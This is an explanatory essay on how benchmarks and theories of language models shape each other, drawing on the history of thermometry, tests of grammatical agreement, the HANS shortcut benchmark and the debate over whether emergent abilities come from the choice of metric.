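# How language model benchmarks and theories of language models shape each other

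## How a test and a theory depend on each other

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are computer programs that predict text. A model's behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which an automatic procedure sets during training. Nobody writes out the rules a model works by, so even the developers have to test a new model to find out what it can do. To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

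Researchers have proposed theories of language models that explain why a model behaves as it does and predict behaviour nobody has yet observed. Benchmarks and these theories depend on each other. Whoever picks the tasks for a benchmark assumes something about how models work, and the results can support or refute that assumption.

### Training a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and passes the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 to the network. The network converts each number into a vector, a long list of values that encodes what the token might mean, then revises each vector based on the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the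 animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Engineers call this operation attention and the design around it the transformer. Finally, the network estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −log *p*. The loss is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that it trained its largest model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens, and then on about 1.9 trillion that were chosen more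 carefully. The objective doesn't include arithmetic or translation as goals, but models that had only learned to predict text turned out to solve a wide range of tasks, which surprised the field.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant or a reasoner. Developers train it to follow instructions, and then to produce output that human raters prefer. They also train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained separate versions in five domains, including search and scientific reasoning. An automatic verifier scored each attempt, training favoured the successful ones, and the team merged the versions into one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training. A theory based only on next-token prediction therefore leaves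 out a growing share of what determines a model's behaviour.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark consists of items, which are individual questions or tasks, and a metric, which turns a model's outputs into a score. The results are usually aggregated, so a model that gets 430 of 500 items right scores 86 per cent. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) takes as its example GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics word problems. Its metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. Of the 445 benchmarks the paper reviewed, 81 per cent used exact match for at least some of their scoring.

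Each part involves an assumption. Exact match assumes that a right answer has only one form, so a model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong receives no credit. A plain average assumes that every item is worth the same. Readers make the largest assumption when they interpret the score. GSM8K is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call a property that must be inferred from test results a construct.

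### Four kinds of theory

Researchers have built theories of language models from four starting points: the training objective, the architecture, the mechanisms inside the network, and statistical patterns in behaviour.

In 2024, McCoy and colleagues reasoned from the training objective that a network that has learned to predict likely text should do better when the right answer is itself likely text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to make no difference. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that when GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29. The number 30 presumably appears more often in ordinary writing. Such a gap makes no sense under the everyday idea of being able to count.

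An argument from architecture concerns what a network can or cannot do however long it trains. Before the transformer, most language systems were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and kept everything they had gathered in a hidden state of fixed size. Because that state cannot hold an unlimited amount of text, a recurrent network partway through a novel has to compress or overwrite the early chapters. One can therefore predict, without running the network, that it will fail to connect details far apart. The prediction does not apply to transformers, which process the whole input together and have no such bottleneck.

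Interpretability researchers look for the parts of a network that produce its behaviour. Keller and Eisenmann review studies that found circuits (groups of connected units) that support reasoning in several steps. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country where the Danube rises. If a circuit first computes Germany and then Berlin, an experimenter who replaces the internal representation of Germany with that of France should get the answer Paris. A model that had only memorised the question and its answer would not respond this way.

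The statistical approach forecasts benchmark scores without explaining why they should rise. The K2 Team had to choose a mixture of training text before it could try the alternatives at full size, so it ran small experiments and used them to forecast the benchmark scores each mixture would reach at production scale. Based on those forecasts, it chose a mixture heavy in ordinary web text. Without an explanation for the scores, the approach gives no warning of where the pattern will break. But it produces numbers that a later training run can contradict, whereas many looser claims about what models "understand" can't be tested this way.

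### The measurement circle

Suppose a model does well on a researcher's new test of reasoning. The result is evidence that the model reasons only if the test measures reasoning. To judge whether it does, the researcher needs a theory of what reasoning is and how it leads to right answers, but testing that theory requires measuring how well models reason. Checking the new test against a measure that everybody already trusts would avoid this circularity, but as Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* points out, anyone who had a perfect measure of reasoning would not need the benchmark.

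A dispute from 2023 illustrates the difficulty. Psychologists study theory of mind, the ability to track what other people believe, with stories in which a character is mistaken. In one story, somebody finds a bag labeled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and the test-taker has to work out what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, passed tests like this. Ullman then changed the stories so that the character was no longer mistaken, for instance by making the bag transparent. Keller and Eisenmann recount that the model often missed the change, and Ullman concluded that such models probably did not have theory of mind. But the model might represent beliefs well enough and answer wrongly because it doesn't know that people can see through a transparent bag. Which explanation one prefers depends on what one thinks tracking a belief requires, and the test was supposed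 to settle that question.

### How thermometry got out of the circle

Physicists once had the same trouble with temperature. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, reconstructs how they dealt with it. Suppose three thermometers contain mercury, alcohol and water. Each is marked 0 at the liquid's level when water freezes and 100 at its level when water boils, and the stretch between is divided into a hundred equal parts. The marks guarantee that the three thermometers agree at 0 and 100, but their readings differ at temperatures in between.

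| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Every number in the table is correct as a report of how far a liquid has risen. A reading of 26 on the water thermometer means that the water has risen 26 per cent of the distance between the two marks. Converting that reading to a temperature requires a law. Chang writes it as *X* = *f*(*Y*), where *Y* is what the observer sees (the height of the liquid), *X* is what the observer wants to know, and *f* is the law connecting them. The equal divisions on the mercury tube presuppose that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. Checking this would mean plotting the volume of mercury against the real temperature, which would require a thermometer already known to be right. The same goes for alcohol and water, so nobody could know in advance that any of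 the three readings was true. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek for "law".

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, tried to calculate true temperatures and compare thermometers against them. Mixing equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees should give water at 50 degrees, and a mercury thermometer in the mixture read 48.7. Thermometers filled with other liquids were further off. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, and De Luc declared that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree whether it is cold or nearly boiling. John Dalton rejected this assumption in 1808 and argued from his own theory of heat that the mixtures must be warmer than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy's theory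 implied that they must be cooler, and deciding between the two required a thermometer that was already known to be reliable.

Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist, got further in the 1840s by setting aside the question of which thermometer was true and requiring only that thermometers of one type agree with each other, a condition he called comparability. The idea was that a real quantity has only one value in a given situation, so a type of instrument that gives several values cannot be measuring it correctly. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings varied with the glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer of ordinary glass read 354.0 and one of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5. Regnault also compared air thermometers filled with air at different densities, and these passed, staying within 0.3 of a degree of each other up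 to about 340 degrees.

Regnault's test relied on hardly any theory of heat, so its result did not depend on whether Dalton's side or Haüy's was right. It could rule out types of thermometer, but Granados Mateo stresses in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had not proved the air thermometer correct, only more consistent than its rivals. Chang adds that the outcome was partly luck, since several types might have passed and still disagreed with one another, or none might have passed. Regnault also used mercury thermometers, the type he was discrediting, to correct for the air in his air thermometer's thin connecting tubes. The tubes held so little air that any error in this correction hardly mattered.

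Chang calls this epistemic iteration, which *Inventing Temperature* defines as a "process in which successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one," serve to advance the aims of inquiry. One begins with a measure known to be imperfect, uses it to learn something about the world, and then uses that knowledge to improve the measure. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* (2023), Chang starts with bodily sensation. People first trusted a liquid in a glass tube because it rose when they felt warm and sank when they felt cold. But if someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in the same bucket of lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. The tube gives a single reading for that water, so from then on people could use it to correct the sensations that had first led them to trust it.

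Later stages followed the same pattern. To find the freezing point of mercury, Henry Cavendish had to assume that mercury behaves regularly all the way down to that point. Claude Pouillet later compared an air thermometer, a thermocouple and several alcohol thermometers in extreme cold, and their readings converged on about −40 degrees. None of these instruments was guaranteed to be accurate, but their agreement made each one more credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* makes the general point that scientists could not work out what temperature is separately from what counts as measuring it, so they refined their answers to both questions together. This process can fail, and Chang counts alchemy among the starting points that eventually led nowhere.

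### From thermometers back to benchmarks

For benchmarks, the corresponding worry is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. A test can be consistent without being valid. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes a hypothetical coding benchmark that ranks models almost identically on every run, but whose items come from a tutorial website that was in the top-scoring models' training data. The benchmark would meet Regnault's standard of agreement between runs, but its scores reflect memory for particular solutions rather than the ability to program. Researchers therefore look for further evidence of validity, such as scores that correlate strongly with those on other tests of the same construct and much less with those on tests of something else. A language model, unlike a bath of water, may have trained on the instrument that measures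 it, and scholars disagree about what validity is. But any account of validity requires a reason to believe that the construct produces the score, rather than something that happens to accompany it.

In work on language models, sometimes a theory comes first and yields a test. McCoy and colleagues compared counting on lists of 29 and 30 letters because they expected a gap in models trained on next-token prediction. Hardly anyone writing an ordinary counting exam would think to make that comparison. In other cases a test comes first and the theory has to change. Models' errors on Ullman's transparent-bag story looked like evidence that they cannot represent beliefs at all. In 2025, Pi and colleagues added to the stories what such details imply, for example that a person looking at a transparent bag sees what is in it, and many of the errors went away. Much of the trouble had been with what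 the models knew about bags, so any later test of theory of mind would have to control for that knowledge.

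## Tests of grammar and shortcuts, 2016 to 2020

In the mid-2010s the leading language models were recurrent networks, which processed a sentence as a string of words. Most linguists think that words group into phrases, that phrases sit inside larger phrases, and that many rules of grammar refer to these groupings. An English verb, for example, agrees with its subject however many words come between them. Standard recurrent networks had no such groupings built in, so linguists wanted to know whether the networks could learn these rules from text alone.

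### Subject-verb agreement

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested whether a network can make a verb agree with its subject. The network reads the start of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and must predict whether the next verb will be singular or plural. The answer is plural, because the subject is "keys". A network that had only learned to match the verb to the nearest noun would predict singular, because of "cabinet". Linguists call a misleading noun like this an attractor. "The roses in the vase by the door are red" has two attractors, "vase" and "door".

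The researchers took about 1.35 million such items from Wikipedia and used 9 per cent of them to train a small LSTM, a recurrent network that is good at retaining information over long stretches of text. It got only 0.83 per cent of the test items wrong. But another network that saw only the nouns in each sentence still got about 95 per cent right, because in most sentences the subject is close to the verb and nothing misleading comes between them. The low overall error rate was therefore weak evidence that the LSTM had learned grammar, so the researchers sorted the items by difficulty. When the last noun between subject and verb was an attractor, the LSTM's error rate rose to about 6 per cent. With four attractors it was 17.6 per cent, while the nouns-only network got as many as 84 per cent wrong.

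During training, this LSTM had received the correct answer for every verb. Linzen and colleagues also trained a language model of the same size, which learned only to predict the next word. They counted an item as correct if the model gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong form. The model got 6.78 per cent of items wrong overall and did worse than guessing on the hardest ones. A Google model with about a billion parameters, then among the best, got 28.5 per cent of items with a single attractor wrong. Linzen and colleagues concluded that a network does not learn agreement from predicting words, and that developers who need agreement should train for it directly.

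This conclusion lasted less than two years. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent networks only on word prediction, in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. Their test included nonsense sentences such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously", where the meaning gives no clue about which noun goes with the verb. The networks reliably predicted agreement over long distances, and in Italian, where the researchers also tested people, the networks did almost as well as the people. Linzen was an author of both papers. The second made it hard to maintain that word prediction could not teach a network a rule based on sentence structure.

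### Minimal pairs

Comparing "is" with "are" is a special case of a method linguists already used. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one small respect, where one is acceptable and the other is not. A language model gives every sentence a probability, which is the product of the probabilities it gives each word after the words before it:

*P*(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ) = *P*(*w*₁) × *P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × *P*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

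A model gets an item right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one. Length and rare words lower a sentence's probability regardless of its grammar, so the two sentences have to match in length and share nearly all their words. The test requires no extra training, so the model had already learned from text whatever it gets right.

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. A program generated the sentences from templates that linguists had written, and individual people agreed with the intended answers 88.6 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent. A model that only tracks sequences of five words scored 61.2 per cent, an LSTM scored 69.8, and GPT-2, an OpenAI transformer from 2019, scored 81.5.

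The average hides large differences between types of sentence. GPT-2 did better than people on pairs like "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", but scored 14 points below them on islands, the parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of. For example, "Which bikes is John fixing?" is fine, but "Which is John fixing bikes?" isn't. Attractors still lowered GPT-2's accuracy on agreement by 22 points.

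Even within one area of grammar, a good score did not guarantee that a model had learned the rule. In "Brett knew what many waiters find", "what" stands in for the missing object of "find". The models generally detected the error when a clause with "what" had no missing object, but they failed to detect that "Brett knew that many waiters find" lacks the object it needs. A model that had learned how "what" relates to the missing object should detect both errors, so Warstadt and colleagues cautioned against treating a high score as proof of human-like knowledge.

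They also measured how quickly scores improved with more training text. They estimated that, if the trend continued, the LSTM and a transformer called Transformer-XL would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people in the hardest areas. That is more than six million times the 15.1 trillion tokens the K2 Team used to train its largest model. GPT-2's score on islands already gave reason to doubt this extrapolation. At Transformer-XL's rate of improvement, increasing the training text from its roughly 100 million tokens to GPT-2's estimated 8 billion should have added two or three points, but GPT-2 scored 22 points higher than Transformer-XL.

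### Inference and the HANS benchmark

Other researchers tested understanding through natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The best-known benchmark was MNLI, for which paid online workers wrote hypotheses for premises from many kinds of text. For instance, "You have never outwitted me" contradicts "You outwitted me". BERT, a Google transformer that had learned to fill in missing words, scored 84 per cent after further training on MNLI's examples, while people scored about 92. Many took scores like BERT's as a measure of how well a model understood language.

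McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using shortcuts, rules that give right answers on a test's common items without requiring the ability the test is meant to measure. They proposed that a model might accept any hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise (lexical overlap), any that copies an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence), or any that copies a complete grammatical unit of it (constituent). They had reason to expect this, having counted 2,158 examples in MNLI's training data where lexical overlap gives the right answer and only 261 where it gives the wrong one. About half of those 261 had a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them by learning a separate rule about "not".

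They then built HANS, a benchmark of 30,000 items on which the shortcuts are right half the time. For example, the premise might be "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, so a model relying on lexical overlap will answer that the hypothesis follows. It doesn't, because the premise says that the actor paid the doctor. If the hypothesis were "The actor paid the doctor", the shortcut and the grammar would both give the right answer, and nobody could tell which one the model had used. BERT's accuracy on the two halves of HANS was as follows.

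| Shortcut | An item on which it fails | Accuracy where the shortcut is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

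On passive sentences like the one about the doctor and the actor, BERT scored 0 per cent where the shortcut fails. Its average over the whole benchmark was about 55 per cent, which alone would have looked like guessing. But its separate scores on the half where the shortcut works and the half where it fails look like those of a model that almost always answers "it follows".

Human results suggest that the items were not simply too hard. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent. Online workers found HANS harder than MNLI, with 76 per cent correct, but their accuracy was nearly the same on the two halves (75 and 77 per cent), so their mistakes did not follow the pattern these shortcuts would cause.

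McCoy and colleagues next added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to the MNLI training data, an increase of about 8 per cent. BERT then scored 100 per cent on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI did not fall. To test whether it had only memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some types of sentence left out. The results were mixed. On items like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", with the false conclusion "The doctors saw the manager", BERT's accuracy rose from 25 to 97 per cent without training on that type. But when the added data contained only passives whose hypotheses do not follow, accuracy on passives whose hypotheses do follow fell from 100 per cent to 0, probably because BERT had learned another shortcut, rejecting every passive.

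### The same model trained a hundred times

All these figures for BERT trained on MNLI alone came from a single training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) repeated the training 100 times, starting each time from the same pretrained network. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

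On MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On the HANS items where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, they scored between 5 and 55 per cent. For simple swaps, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", the range was 0 to 66 per cent. Nobody could have told from the MNLI scores which models often took word order into account and which ignored it.

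The original HANS result was therefore partly due to chance. The single BERT model in that study scored 0 per cent on swaps, but the 100 runs averaged 19 per cent. All 100 runs failed on passives, with none getting more than 4 per cent right.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different parameter settings fit MNLI equally well, and that small random details determine which one training reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the BERTs that did relatively well on lexical overlap and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss. Researchers have since used variation between training runs to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow.

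### Whether the model or the data was at fault

A model that fails on HANS may never have learned the grammar it needs, or it may have learned the grammar in pretraining but not use it because MNLI hardly ever required it. HANS scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Goldberg had already found in 2019 that BERT did well on subject-verb agreement, which hinted at the second explanation because agreement takes some ability to tell subjects from objects.

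In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) worked out what each explanation predicts. If BERT lacks the grammar, it should need many examples of each construction, and learning one should barely improve its performance on the others. If BERT has the grammar but isn't using it, a few examples of one construction should be enough to improve its performance on several. They swapped the subject and object of sentences from MNLI, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled the new sentence as not following from the original.

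Adding 1,215 such pairs, well under 1 per cent of the training data, raised accuracy on the overlap items where the shortcut fails from 28 to 73 per cent. On the HANS swaps, 405 pairs were enough for a perfect score. Accuracy also rose on constructions absent from the added data, from 33 to 83 per cent for relative clauses and from 41 to 89 per cent for prepositional phrases. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words brought no improvement.

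Accuracy dropped on the items where the shortcut is right, as it would if the added examples had just made BERT more likely to answer "it does not follow". But that general shift should also have helped with passives, where accuracy reached only 13 per cent. Min and colleagues think BERT may have lacked a good representation of passives. For most of the other overlap constructions, the experiment supports the view that BERT already represented the grammar but MNLI had not trained BERT to use it.

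Architecture probably made some difference as well. In the original HANS study, a network that received each sentence's grammatical tree as input scored 11 per cent on the constituent items where the shortcut fails, compared with 1 and 3 per cent for two networks trained on the same data without the tree. All three scored far below chance.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presented shortcut learning as a general account of how neural networks fail, in vision as well as language. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had already noted that a network that recognises monkeys labelled a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars usually appear with people in its training pictures. The account implies that a test set drawn from the same source as the training data cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. To expose it, a test needs items on which the suspected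 shortcut and the intended ability give different answers. Researchers later applied the same idea to mathematics by altering familiar questions.

### Where later models stand

Agreement is now nearly a solved problem for language models. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) includes subject-verb agreement as a control because current models already handle it well. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) finds that seven open models use the same internal units for different kinds of agreement, which fits a shared rule better than a collection of memorised patterns.

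Other parts of grammar have improved less. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 studies and found that the best model matched or beat people in 7 of 11 BLiMP areas. The median model scored above 85 per cent on every kind of agreement but below 75 on islands, quantifiers and several other areas. These figures are limited evidence about the newest systems, because more than half of the review's data comes from BERT and its variants, and the best model it identifies, RoBERTa-large, dates from 2019. Models show a similar pattern on *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a newer Romanian benchmark, with high overall accuracy but continuing trouble with extraction, the kind of movement that islands restrict.

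BERT still fails HANS when trained on MNLI. *UNMASK* (2026) reports accuracy of 84.6 per cent on MNLI, 52.4 per cent on HANS and 9.5 per cent on the overlap items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A method for finding shortcuts and discouraging them during training raised the last figure to 54.3 per cent, but with a standard deviation of 19 points across three runs. Results therefore still seem to vary widely between runs, as they did for the 100 BERTs.

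Larger models do better. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without training it on the task. The model scored 91 per cent on MNLI and 82 per cent on HANS. This fits the idea that BERT learned its shortcuts from MNLI's training examples, but GPT-4o also differs from BERT in size, pretraining data and post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

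Size alone does not ensure that a model does well on HANS. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports HANS scores between 50 and 57 per cent for models of up to 32 billion parameters, trained on just 32 examples from SNLI, an older inference dataset. Most of these models had barely learned SNLI either, so their scores are weak evidence of shortcuts. One OPT model provides stronger evidence, since it scored 83 per cent on SNLI but 57 on HANS.

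Developers had mostly stopped reporting inference benchmarks by then. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that only GPT-3's paper included one among the major release papers for large language models. They tested Llama and Mistral models and found that HANS and MNLI could still separate stronger models from weaker ones if the prompt contained a few worked examples. But MNLI's official answers had become a problem. The researchers reviewed 40 items that the largest Llama model was marked wrong on, and all of them were open to interpretation. One asks whether "Annexing Cuba is a great idea" contradicts a remark that you could annex Cuba but "they wouldn't like that a bit". The official answer is yes, but the model and 31 of 100 people answered that the statement neither follows from the remark nor contradicts it.

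## Sudden abilities and the choice of metric, 2022 to 2026

Language models grew from 340 million parameters in the largest version of BERT to 540 billion in Google's PaLM by 2022. As models grew, their pretraining loss fell along a smooth curve called a scaling law, which developers could extend to predict the loss of a model they had not yet trained. But scores on some benchmarks stayed at the level of guessing through several increases in size and then rose steeply. Researchers disagreed about whether the models had changed abruptly or the scoring rules only made it look that way. The question also has practical importance, because a dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly.

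### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models.

Their evidence was a set of plots of benchmark scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. One plot covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication problems from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that many researchers contributed. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better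 than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, given one worked example, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters with neither change. Wei and colleagues therefore saw tasks that no existing model could do as candidates for future emergence.

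"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) did not claim that an ability requires one particular model size, since better training data might bring it out in a smaller model. The paper also considered whether the choice of metric made abilities look sudden. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance, so the scores hid some progress. But the paper treated this explanation as incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right, and the loss did not predict the model size at which a jump would occur.

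### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, explained emergent abilities mainly by the choice of metric. They distinguished appearing sharply from appearing unpredictably, and argued that a scoring rule could produce both effects while the models improved smoothly.

Suppose that the loss per token falls with the number of parameters *N* as a power law, where *c* is a constant and α is negative:

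loss(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^α

Since the loss is −log *p*, the probability of the right token is

*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α)

This probability rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that the answer is *L* tokens long and that the metric is exact match, so that all *L* have to be right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the model's accuracy is about *p* multiplied by itself *L* times:

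accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives the following figures.

| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Between the second and third rows, the model becomes about a fifth more likely to get each token right, but more than five times as likely to get the whole answer right. A researcher who counted wrong tokens would see steady progress, while one who used exact match would see a jump from a model that can hardly do the task to one that usually can.

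Small tests exaggerate the effect. The model in the first row gets about one answer in a thousand right, so on a test of 100 items it will probably score zero, the same as a model with no ability. Multiple-choice scoring can produce a jump even when the answer is a single token. On an item with two options, a model whose probability for the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no credit to full credit.

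The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge, because one mistake in an addition problem can cause others. They used the formula as an approximation and tested whether real scores followed it.

### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and vision

They first gave four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest sizes. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. The jump disappeared, and the models improved steadily with size. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

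Several of the other models with reported jumps were private, so the researchers analysed published results for BIG-Bench. They reasoned that if a model had changed abruptly, the change should show up under any reasonable metric. Of 39 metrics in BIG-Bench, at most five showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92 per cent occurred under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. The jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy also disappeared when the researchers rescored the same tasks with the Brier score. This metric adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives the options and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others.

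The number of metrics that show a jump depends on how one detects it. Schaeffer and his co-authors divided the total change in score by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes, which they calculated using the median of the squared steps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that disputes their evidence, considers four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The total change is 85 points and the typical step is 10, which gives 8.5. This is below the threshold for emergence, even though the final step is 70 points. The survey also cites tasks, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, where changing the metric did not remove the jump.

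The researchers tried to create jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and accuracy on single images rose smoothly with size. When they gave credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They produced another jump by training networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, then counting only the reconstructions whose error fell below a cutoff. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models.

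*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to an interview with Miranda that AIhub published under the same title (2024). In an earlier version, the authors had written that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". They narrowed this conclusion in the conference version, writing that the choice of metric was possibly responsible for some of these abilities and that language models might still have emergent abilities.

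### Exact answers and thresholds in loss

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), replied that people often want exactly correct answers from a model. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38. The answer 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to measure whether the model can add. Wei agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the score people care about, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. The substitute was also not smooth on some tasks, such as transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss had a large kink.

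In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of number of parameters. Number of parameters is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, for instance, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because Meta had trained it on more and better text. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size and however many tokens they had trained on.

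On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Du and colleagues checked whether the metric caused this threshold on MMLU and C-Eval. The threshold remained when they measured the probability of the correct option, which changes continuously.

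The Brier score did fall before the threshold, but this was not evidence of ability. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, and so knows nothing about the question, gets a Brier score of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.75

Until the loss reached the threshold, the models' Brier scores were no better than chance. A model that is confidently wrong can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. This effect could have smoothed some of the LaMDA curves that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used as evidence.

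Du and colleagues redefined an emergent ability as one that models with lower pretraining loss have and models with higher loss lack. This explains why the size at which an ability appears varies between model families, since a smaller model can reach the same loss with more training. But the loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their set-up, because loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer divides it. Scores also climbed gradually once models passed the threshold, so the experiment is better evidence that some abilities are hard to predict than that they appear all at once.

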